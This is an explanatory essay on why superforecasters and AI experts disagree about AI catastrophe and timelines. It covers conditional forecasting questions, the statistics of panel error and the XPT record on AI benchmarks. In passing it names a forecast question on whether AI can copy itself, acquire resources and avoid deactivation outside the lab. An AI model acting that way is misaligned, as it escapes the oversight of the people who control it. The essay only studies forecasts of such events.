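Suppose she gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance. She also thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming event by 2030, which would raise her forecast to 3.37%. If the event doesn't happen, her forecast will fall to 0.41%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, or about 1%. This must match her current forecast, because if she expected her forecast to rise on average, she should raise it now. FRI compares the value of learning whether such an event will happen with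 the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In this case, the first is worth about a tenth as much as the second. A question about an event that would convince her completely would be worth very little if she considered the event almost impossible.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the measure in *Conditional Trees* to look for better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

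The most informative question was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffective. On average, it was 6.3% as informative to the eight forecasters as knowing whether AI will cause extinction. The best question resolving by 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems will restrict people's rights on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites reached only 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

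The exact figures mean little because they come from eight people's quick guesses about remote possibilities. But the study suggests that the questions people usually argue about online do little to explain why they disagree over extinction. The superforecasters also learned less than the experts from questions about whether anyone has succeeded in aligning AI, and gave more weight to concrete harm.

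The adversarial collaboration used the same approach and added a measure of how much an answer would narrow the disagreement between two people. The organisers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. The best question was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

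For a typical pair, the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Most of this would come from the concerned participants becoming less worried if the years pass without such a finding. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points because the concerned member would become much more worried, while a "no" would narrow it to about 19.

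The 5% figure doesn't rule out different expectations about the near future as the main cause of the disagreement. It is low partly because of arithmetic, since someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or above. FRI also asked about each event separately, and several surprises together might have a much larger effect. The result is better evidence that no single discovery by 2030 will settle the argument than that facts don't matter to it.

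### The case for different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups have different views of the world that go beyond AI. The sceptics expected complex changes to take a long time and thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned participants thought it was that the species will survive alongside something smarter.

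They also trusted different people. If the median XPT superforecaster gave extinction from AI at least a 5% chance in 2030, the median sceptic would raise their own forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. A sceptic might respond this way because they think whatever persuades other superforecasters is probably good evidence, but don't think the same of whatever persuades alignment researchers.

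Participants could also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Both views appeared in each group of forecasters, so their assumptions don't divide neatly into two camps.

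Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's post objected that nobody had shown a general difference in outlook between the concerned and sceptical groups. FRI observed that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, but it didn't check whether they reason this way about other subjects. One commenter suggested that they may have had no choice, because nothing like an AI takeover has happened before. Anyone who expects one needs a theory to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to history.

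Another commenter agreed with this explanation but thought it left the concerned group with a problem, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a fair reason to doubt the argument somewhat, but it would be a stronger one if those records included questions for which history was a bad guide.

The XPT partly tests whether the difference goes beyond AI. Its experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. That fits a general difference in outlook plus something specific to AI. But "different starting assumptions" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for, so it deserves less confidence than a cause that someone has measured directly.

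### Disagreement about arrival and about what follows

The two groups in the collaboration agreed closely on one forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 someone will have developed AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. But when FRI asked when AI will displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

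The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Even if AI could do most mental tasks, important ones might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

Forecasters who agree about 2100 can still disagree about dates, since someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 might both give a 90% chance of it by 2100. The groups did disagree about fast economic change. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of a year with more than 15% world growth by 2070, against 2% for the median sceptic, and their groups' ranges didn't overlap.

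FRI also asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of a very bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three medians add up to more than 30% because medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the median for the whole.)

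Before 2100, the groups' forecasts differ by a factor of less than five, compared with more than 150 for existential catastrophe. Much of the gap between superforecasters and worried experts therefore concerns only the most extreme outcomes. The similar totals over 1,000 years are less meaningful, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

The 2025 METR pilot makes the contrast between arrival and consequences clearer. Its ten superforecasters gave a median 8% chance that AI progress, measured by effective compute, will run at three times its earlier pace for two years before 2029. The eight experts gave 20%. When METR asked both groups to assume that AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%.

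We would expect this pattern if the two groups had different information, or different expectations about one particular fact. The superforecasters seem to have been less sure that AI would become so good at research, but they drew nearly the same conclusion as the experts once they assumed that it had. How closely the groups agree depends on which fact they assume, though. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take about a day, partly because many already expected it by 2027. The groups also agreed less when they assumed that an expert panel agrees AI can replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

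The two groups did not reach similar agreement about the effects on society. METR asked for the chance of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. When they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. If both had tripled their forecasts, for example, a superforecaster would have gone from 0.5% to 1.5% and an expert from 18% to 54%.

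Some of that gap may exist because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, while only some of the superforecasters did. But the superforecasters also doubted that AGI itself would have such effects, because of physical limits and because people would probably intervene. METR warns that some of its figures are fragile because the sample was small and individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

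Together, the two projects suggest that superforecasters and experts disagree more about what advanced AI will do to the world than about whether it will arrive. The XPT's follow-up also suggests this, because most of the gap between their extinction forecasts remained when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. New evidence about what AI can do should therefore bring their timelines closer together but may leave their forecasts of catastrophe far apart.

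### What this says about division among superforecasters

All of this compares superforecasters with other people, and the reasons two groups differ may not explain why members of one group disagree with each other. The adversarial collaboration is especially weak evidence on disagreement among superforecasters, because FRI accepted sceptics only if they had forecast less than a 1% chance of catastrophe. People like the five Good Judgment reviewers who gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance couldn't have joined the sceptics. The collaboration's findings also don't apply directly to timelines, because its two groups nearly agreed about 2100, while Good Judgment's superforecasters split into two clusters on timelines.

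Sceptics who agree that the risk is low may still have quite different pictures of the future. Their initial forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a range far wider in log-odds than the gap between the two groups' medians. They also disagreed among themselves more than the concerned participants did about which events would change their minds. For example, five sceptics thought rapid economic growth would raise the risk, two thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect.

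Noise clearly accounts for some of the disagreement too. FRI asked two of the questions twice, first for a ten-minute forecast and later for a more careful one. One was about AI causing two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than their forecast without any such incidents. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. On the question about METR's tests, which FRI reworded slightly, the sceptics' figure rose from 0.25% to 1%.

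Extra thought may have uncovered good reasons for changes of this size, so they aren't necessarily pure noise. But they show that a superforecaster's quick answer about an unlikely event can be off by a factor of four in her own later judgment. A difference between 0.3% and 1% in a survey may therefore mean very little. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the gap between 15% and 82.5%, the medians of Good Judgment's two clusters on APS systems.

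Organisers could better test why superforecasters disagree with each other by recruiting those with the highest and lowest forecasts on a single panel and putting them through FRI's eight-week format. They could first ask everyone to explain the key terms in their own words, to reveal any differences in how people interpret them. After a month, they could repeat some questions without showing people their earlier answers, to measure the noise in their forecasts. If a large gap remained after the discussion, it would probably come from different assumptions.

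The reason forecasters disagree affects how far a reader should move towards the panel's aggregate. They can disagree for several reasons at once, so more than one row below may apply.

| Source of division | Its sign | What it implies for weight |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the question | Written explanations describe different events; the gap shrinks when someone defines the term | Use only the answers that share the reader's meaning; if nobody can separate them, give the aggregate little weight |
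| Different information | The gap shrinks when people share what they know or assume the same fact | Give the aggregate more weight than any one member, and prefer forecasts made after discussion |
| Carelessness or noise | The same person's answers change on repetition or contradict each other | Keep most of the aggregate's weight, since averaging removes much of the noise; ignore small differences between tiny probabilities |
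| Different starting assumptions | The gap survives discussion; people draw opposite conclusions from the same news | Give the aggregate less weight, since it depends on who took part; judge the assumptions directly or keep both views in play |

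## What disagreement does and does not reveal about error

Good Judgment's reviewers put the chance that alignment will be difficult anywhere from 5% to 100%, so many of them must have been far from the right answer, whatever that is. Their average could still have been close to it. An exact formula relates the error of an average to the errors of the individual estimates. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) derives it for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numbers.

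### The error of an average

Let t be the right answer, f one member's forecast and m the mean of all the forecasts. Then:

f − t = (f − m) + (m − t)

(f − t)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

average of (f − t)² = average of (f − m)² + (m − t)²

The middle term disappears in the last line because the differences between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. The average of (f − m)² is the spread, measured as a variance (the square of the standard deviation). Rearranging gives:

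squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − spread

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2034, 2046 and 2070. Their mean is 2050, and they differ from it by 16, 4 and 20 years, so the spread, measured as the average squared difference, is (256 + 16 + 400) / 3 = 224. The table shows a check of the formula for two possible arrival dates.

| | AGI arrives in 2044 | AGI arrives in 2080 |
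|---|---|---|
| Members' squared errors | 100, 4 and 676 | 2,116, 1,156 and 100 |
| Average of these | 260 | 1,124 |
| Spread | 224 | 224 |
| Squared error of the mean | 36 (6 years out) | 900 (30 years out) |

The members' average squared error can't be smaller than the spread, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, because the squared error of the mean can't be negative. The square root of 224 is about 15, so these three forecasters have a typical error (the square root of their average squared error) of at least 15 years, whenever AGI arrives. Similarly, whatever the right probabilities are, Good Judgment's reviewers had a typical error of at least 28 percentage points on alignment difficulty and 31 on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070. This is a good reason not to rely on a single superforecaster quoted by a journalist.

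The spread sets no such limit on the error of the mean. The three forecasters disagree by the same amount in both columns, but their mean is off by 6 years in one and 30 years in the other.

The formula applies to the mean, but most surveys publish medians, and a median's squared error can be larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. If two people forecast 2040 and a third correctly forecasts 2070, the median has a squared error of 900, while the three individual squared errors average 600.

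### More diversity is not always better

Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls the formula the diversity prediction theorem. In *Making the Difference*, he takes it to show mathematically that diverse ways of predicting matter as much as accurate ones. Spread and average error have equal weight in the formula, but they don't vary independently. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page's use of mathematics and argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem.

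A panel can become more diverse while its average forecast gets worse. If the last of the three forecasters says 2130 instead of 2070, the spread rises from 224 to 1,824. But if AGI arrives in 2044, the members' average squared error rises even more, from 260 to 2,500, and their mean forecast is off by 26 years instead of 6.

The formula also supports deference less than it may seem to. It implies that the mean has a smaller squared error than a randomly picked member has on average, if the members disagree at all. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the same is true for many other measures of error, provided they are strictly convex, which roughly means that each extra year of error adds a larger penalty than the one before. The mean can do worse under other measures. If a forecast counts as correct only when it is within five years, and AGI arrives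 in 2044, the mean of 2050 is incorrect, while a random pick has a one-in-three chance of being 2046, which is correct.

*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this arithmetic doesn't give people a reason to adopt the average view. The objection seems right. The formula compares the panel's mean with a random member of the panel. Someone who has studied AI for years and has her own estimate needs to know how large the panel's error is likely to be compared with hers before she can decide whether to defer, and she can't get that from the formula.

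### Personal and shared error

A simple model shows which part of a panel's error can be revealed by disagreement among its members. Suppose each forecast, measured in log-odds, is the right answer plus a shared error and a personal error. The shared error is the same for everyone on the panel, perhaps because they all read the same report. Each member's personal error is independent of everyone else's. Call the variance of the shared error B and the variance of the personal errors S.

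Averaging forecasts partly cancels their personal errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. If n forecasters have independent personal errors, each with variance S, the mean of those errors has variance S/n. The average forecast therefore has an error variance of B + S/n, where B is the variance of the shared error. The shared error moves every forecast equally, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. The spread of the forecasts therefore estimates S but does not measure B.

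For the 20 answers on alignment difficulty, S is about 3.9 when the two answers of 100% are cut to 99%, so the personal errors contribute S/n, or about 0.2, to the average. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1, then B is also 1, which is five times as much. Cutting the two answers to 99.9% instead raises S to 6.5 and S/n to about 0.33, and the shared error still contributes three times as much as the personal errors.

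| Forecast, if B = 1 and S = 3.9 | Error variance | Typical error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.9 | 2.21 |
| Average of 20 reviewers | 1.2 | 1.09 |
| Average of 2,000 reviewers | 1.002 | 1.00 |

With these values, the average forecast of 20 reviewers is about as accurate as the average of four forecasters who are individually just as accurate but whose errors are independent. A panel of any size would be less accurate than five such forecasters, and increasing the panel from 20 reviewers to 2,000 would reduce the average's typical error by less than a tenth.

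Page's slides give a more general version, in which a crowd's expected squared error is its squared bias, plus 1/n of the variance of its members' errors, plus (n − 1)/n of their covariance. The covariance measures how much the errors tend to go in the same direction. In a panel of 20, its weight is 19 times that of the variance, so even a small covariance can add more to the crowd's error than a much larger variance.

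Nobody has measured B for questions about alignment, so the value of 1 is only an illustration. If the right answer were 50%, an error of that size would move the panel average to about 73% or 27%. That doesn't seem too large, since superforecasters' forecasts of AGI by around mid-century rose from 20.5% in 2022 to roughly 40% in 2026, a change of almost 1 in log-odds. This change isn't a direct measurement of shared error, because it came partly from news that nobody had in 2022 and the two surveys used different panels and definitions. But a shared error with a standard deviation of only 0.44 would contribute as much as the reviewers' personal errors, and an error of 0.44 is enough to turn 50% into 61%.

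### What the right answer means

The model requires a right answer for each question, and it isn't obvious what that is when an event can happen only once. It could be the outcome. APS systems will either be feasible by 2070 or not, so the right probability would be 100% or 0%. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula works with this definition. The reviewers' mean of 59% has a squared error of about 0.17 if APS systems are feasible by then and 0.34 if they aren't. In both cases, the reviewers' individual squared errors are on average about 0.095 higher, which is the spread of their forecasts.

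Forecasting error is better measured against the probability that someone would give after weighing all the evidence available at the time without making mistakes than against the outcome. Once the outcome is known, its probability is 0 or 1, which makes its log-odds infinite, so the model can't use it. It would also be odd to count a 70% forecast of rain as a mistake because the day stayed dry. The panel's shared error is then how far its members were all wrong about what the evidence supported.

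Forecasters' answers to a single question can't reveal an error they all share, but their record on a long series of similar questions can. If events to which a panel gives a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time, the panel has a shared error, however closely its members agree. A reader can therefore estimate the shared error on a question only from the forecasters' records on similar questions.

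Some philosophers would say that two careful people could see all the evidence and still reasonably disagree because they started with different beliefs. If so, there may be no single right probability. A reader can then use the probability she would reach if she had all the evidence and made no mistakes, which is what she already wants the panel to help her find.

Dates and quantities are simpler, because AGI will arrive in some particular year or not at all. The shared error then also includes the effects of events nobody could have foreseen. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) model economic forecasts this way in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, with a common component for shocks that would cause errors even if every forecaster did a perfect job. A war in 2040 that delayed AGI by ten years would move every forecaster's error in the same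 direction, but it would not have affected how much they disagreed in 2026.

### Whether a wide spread is itself a warning

The model assumes that S and B are unrelated, which may be wrong. People tend to agree when there is plenty of good evidence and disagree when there is little, and a lack of evidence also makes it easier for everyone to make the same error. If so, a wide spread would be a sign of a large shared error, though not a measure of its size.

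Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks to reproduce a simple wave, adding one example at a time. In one version of the experiment, they chose each new example at random. In the other, they drew 800 random points and chose the one where the networks disagreed most. The networks' average prediction became accurate faster in the second version, because the networks disagreed most where they still had the most to learn. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that agreement doesn't imply accuracy, since strongly biased networks will agree with each other and still be wrong.

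Economists have often used disagreement between forecasters as a substitute for uncertainty, which few surveys measure directly. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros 1992, first published in 1987) tested this with an American survey that asked for probabilities as well as single predictions. Zarnowitz and Lambros focused mainly on 80 people who had each responded at least 12 times between 1968 and 1981, and compared the spread of their predictions with the uncertainty each person stated.

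Disagreement among forecasters was mostly related to their stated uncertainty, but weakly. When the standard deviation of predictions rose by one percentage point, stated uncertainty generally rose by only 0.1 to 0.25 points. For the shortest forecasts, the relationship was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance. Disagreement also understated uncertainty, since the standard deviation across forecasters' inflation predictions averaged 0.54 points, compared with 0.84 for a typical forecaster's own probabilities.

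The same data show how large a shared error can be on ordinary questions. Forecasts of inflation made a little over a year before the end of the target year had an average spread of 0.70 points. Their mean was too low by 1.2 points on average, and its typical error was about 1.8 points, well over twice the spread. For total output in current dollars, the typical error of the mean was about 1.2 points, almost the same as the spread of 1.14. Much of the inflation error must have come from hard-to-foresee shocks in the 1970s. But anyone who had used the forecasters' agreement to judge how far inflation might depart from their mean would have badly underestimated the error.

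Later studies disagree about how closely spread follows uncertainty. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) reviews several of them. Giordani and Söderlind found a substantial link in a longer run of the American data, though others have questioned how they calculated uncertainty. Boero and colleagues found a strong link in a Bank of England survey once they included the 2008 financial crisis, but it came mainly from the start of the crisis. They concluded that spread is useful mainly when it changes a lot.

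Rich and Tracy studied individual responses, rather than averages, from the European Central Bank's survey between 1999 and 2017, which had a little over 40 respondents per quarter. They found a link between disagreement and uncertainty that was too small to matter. Some people consistently stated more uncertainty than others, while disagreement rose and fell with events. Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, also calls disagreement a generally poor proxy for uncertainty in the European survey, but found that the strength of the link depends on how one measures spread, what people are forecasting and how far ahead.

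In 2010, Lahiri and Sheng proposed a model of why the link between disagreement and uncertainty might vary over time. As Rich and Tracy describe it, forecasters start with different beliefs and then receive the same public news. If the news is clear, they give it a lot of weight and their forecasts converge. If it's hard to interpret, they stay closer to their original beliefs, so the spread mostly reflects their initial differences. The model implies that spread should be a worse guide to uncertainty in volatile times, but Rich and Tracy found hardly any link either before or after the financial crisis.

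Most of this research compares spread with the uncertainty that forecasters state, which may differ from their actual error. Zarnowitz and Lambros describe one exception, a 1981 study by Bomberger and Frazer in which the size of forecasters' past errors accounted for 77% of the variation in their disagreement about inflation. But Zarnowitz and Lambros note that errors in the survey tended to persist, which could explain much of the association. The study also used the squared errors of individuals, which Krogh and Vedelsby's formula shows include the spread. Some of the relationship would therefore appear even if spread were unrelated to the error of the average forecast.

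So the evidence only modestly supports the idea that a wide spread is a sign of shared error. How much a reader learns from a wide spread also depends on what she already knew. The reviewers disagreed about alignment roughly six times as much as Karvetski's superforecasters did about ordinary questions. A reader who had assumed that alignment was as predictable as an election should become much more doubtful on seeing this. But a reader who already knows that nobody has built an APS system, and that no past case is much like it, should expect a wide spread and a possibly large shared error, so she learns little more from seeing the spread.

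### Whether to count disagreement as uncertainty

Lahiri and colleagues recommend more caution. They argue that a policymaker should treat a combined forecast as no more certain than the forecast of one expert picked at random from the panel. In the notation above, its error variance would be B + S instead of B + S/n. They point out that more disagreement among experts may indicate more uncertainty, that statisticians who average several models usually include the differences between the models in their estimate of uncertainty, and that central banks lose credibility if the ranges they publish around forecasts are too narrow.

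For the alignment question, this would raise the error variance from 1.2 to 4.9. The range within one typical error of the panel's pooled answer would widen from about 30–79% to about 12–92%. That overstates the error if the reviewers' personal mistakes are independent. In that case, the average squared error of the mean forecast is B + S/n, which is among Lahiri and colleagues' own results. The average of 20 people is then more accurate than one of them, which is the main benefit of asking a panel.

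But the cautious rule works much better when forecasters fall into camps. Fourteen reviewers thought APS systems were likely to be feasible by 2070 and seven thought they weren't. If each camp's view rests on its own assumption, the members of a camp share most of their error, so averaging within the camp removes little of it and the panel is closer to two independent forecasters than to 21.

For the APS question, S is about 3.0, so the simple model gives an S/n of 0.14. The two camps' average log-odds are 1.48 and −1.69 (about 81% and 16%). If we treat the camps as two independent forecasts, with weights of two thirds and one third, the error variance is about 2.8. That is around 20 times the simple model's figure and close to the 3.0 that Lahiri and colleagues' rule would add to B. An estimate from two camps is very imprecise, but even if it were five times too high, the simple model would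 still understate the error variance by a factor of about four.

### Agreement that comes from copying

A narrow spread is reassuring only if forecasters reached their answers independently. Zarnowitz and Lambros give several reasons why economists' forecasts resemble each other. Economists use much of the same public information and the same methods, they see each other's forecasts in surveys and the media, and many may not want to stray far from the prevailing view, a tendency known as herding. Herding may be strongest when the future is hardest to predict, because forecasters then have the most reason to fear being wrong alone. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that this could explain why they didn't find a closer link between spread and uncertainty.

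Herding can make a panel's average less accurate while narrowing its spread, so a reader who sees only the spread would think the panel had improved. Suppose 20 forecasters have a B of 1 and an S of 3.9, as before. They all read a forecast by a well-known person who is no more accurate than they are, and each moves halfway towards it in log-odds. The spread falls from 3.9 to about 1.0. But every forecast now contains half of the well-known person's own error, and averaging can't remove it. The error variance of the average therefore rises from 1.2 to 2.0.

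If the forecasters had instead moved halfway towards their own average, the spread would have fallen just as much, but the average would have been no more or less accurate. If they had converged by sharing evidence that some of them lacked, both the spread and the error would have fallen. Someone who sees only the final spread can't distinguish the three cases.

Herding has limits. Zarnowitz and Lambros report that averages of economic forecasts have been more accurate over time than most of the individuals who contributed to them. If everyone copied everyone else, the average would be no better than its members.

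Good Judgment's reviewers had all read Carlsmith's report before giving their first answers, so they may have shared an error even though they worked alone. Samotsvety's members agreed much more closely after weeks of discussion, but that isn't evidence that their average was more accurate, because they may have learned from each other or merely settled on a common view.

Organisers can help readers interpret revised forecasts by collecting forecasts before and after discussion and asking people why they changed their minds. A revised forecast probably contains more information if the forecaster changed it because a colleague pointed out an experiment she had missed, and less if she changed it because hers was the highest in the group.

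### When more disagreement should change a reader's trust

If the alignment answers had been twice as spread out, with an S of 7.8 instead of 3.9, the average's typical error would rise only from 1.09 to 1.18, assuming that B is 1 and the reviewers' personal errors are independent. A reader who already knew that the evidence was thin should therefore trust the average almost as much as before, but individual reviewers a good deal less. A smaller panel's average would be more affected. With only three reviewers, the same change would raise its error variance from 2.3 to 3.6.

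More disagreement should lower her trust in the average when it comes from camps with different starting assumptions, as it may on the APS question, or when it's her first sign that a question is hard. For example, if the same panel used the same method to answer two questions she had expected to be equally easy, a much wider spread of answers on one would be a reason to doubt that question's average more.

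Disagreement should also raise her trust in some cases. Two panels of 20 might have members who are equally accurate individually, each with an error variance of 4.9. In the first panel, B is 1 and S is 3.9, so the average has an error variance of 1.2. In the second, the members have read the same books and worked in the same offices, so B is 3, S is only 1.9, and the average has an error variance of 3.1. The panel that disagrees more has the more accurate average. Krogh and Vedelsby drew the same conclusion about neural networks and suggested training each network on different examples to make them disagree.

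For forecasts of AGI, that would mean recruiting people with different backgrounds and collecting their answers before they talk. The advantage disappears if the extra variety comes from people who know less, as with the forecaster who said 2130. Nobody can yet check whether two panels are equally accurate about AGI, so a reader has to judge this from how the organisers chose the members and how well those members have forecast other things.

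## How to check the forecasters' record on AI

A panel's shared error can only show up in its record on questions with known answers. Few questions about AI have resolved so far, and the largest set comes from the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarizes a 2025 report that scored the forecasts on the 38 questions with answers by the middle of that year. (The tournament had 172 questions on this count, which presumably treats each date in a question as a separate one.)

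### The 38 questions

Only some of the 38 questions were about AI. The rest covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

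The AI questions look different. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
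| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' probabilities about 1 in 500.

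But the four outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster after 2022 than most people expected, which raised all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise with a 9.7% chance would be ordinary bad luck. The four results suggest a shared error, but they aren't enough to measure it precisely.

A rough estimate of the superforecasters' shared error is still possible. In log-odds, their four answers average −2.5 and the experts' average −1.3. Both groups could see the same public evidence, so if the experts judged it correctly, the superforecasters' shared error on these questions was about 1.2, slightly more than the 1 used to illustrate the shared-error model. Raising the superforecasters' 2022 forecast of AGI by 2050 by the same amount would take it from 20.5% to 47%, close to the experts' 45.5% at the time and not far above the 40% by 2047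 that LEAP's superforecasters implied in 2026. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, and the true error could be larger because the experts also expected slower progress than occurred.

Both groups overestimated progress on some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

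The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. They matched the experts overall partly because these results cancelled out. For a reader interested in AI timelines, the AI rows matter more than the overall score, even though there are only four of them.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, also did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat either, which FRI attributes partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

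The superforecasters also gave low forecasts for the causes of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, but less than two and a half at 34%. The XPT's experts were nearly as low as the superforecasters, at 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's figures are estimates, so they don't prove who was right, but they suggest that the superforecasters and experts made some of the same errors.

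### When forecasters are paid to agree

The superforecasters came to agree more about arrival dates during the XPT. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the standard deviation of their median estimates fell by 38% for when one system will pass four tests, and by 42% for whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Among the AI specialists, the standard deviation rose by 35% on the first question and roughly tripled on the second. But only nine specialists answered the first and five the second, so one person's change of mind could account for much of the increase.

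The group that grew closer together was therefore the one that had been further off on the AI benchmarks, which is a good reason not to treat growing agreement as a sign of accuracy. It doesn't show that the discussion made the superforecasters less accurate, because the arrival questions haven't resolved and differ from the benchmark questions. The superforecasters could still be right about 2060 despite being wrong about 2025.

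The tournament's rewards may have contributed to the agreement. On long-range questions, FRI paid people for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. The prize increases as the squared distance between the person's prediction and that median decreases.

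They explain the difficulty with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three win a prize if their answers match. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone answers zero, nobody gains by changing, and the same is true of the other two numbers. The prize alone therefore doesn't favour the careful answer. It does if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious work, and everyone believes that serious work leads to the same number.

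The last condition is doubtful for AI. FRI's adversarial collaboration showed that people can work on the question for weeks and still reach very different answers. Suppose a superforecaster believes there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2050 but expects the other group's median to be 20%. If FRI pays her for matching that median, she can expect to earn the most by answering 20%, however good her reasons for 60% are.

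Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and offer two replies. If the other forecasters are known to be accurate, a forecaster would be unwise to assume they are biased. And if she has evidence that others might miss, someone in a large group will probably find it too. If 50 people each have a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%.

Both replies are convincing for ordinary questions. But the first assumes that the forecasters' record applies to the question at hand, and whether it applies to AI is what the reader is trying to find out. The second works for articles but not for starting assumptions, because if a third of the other group shares her assumption, the median will still be close to the majority's view, however large the group is.

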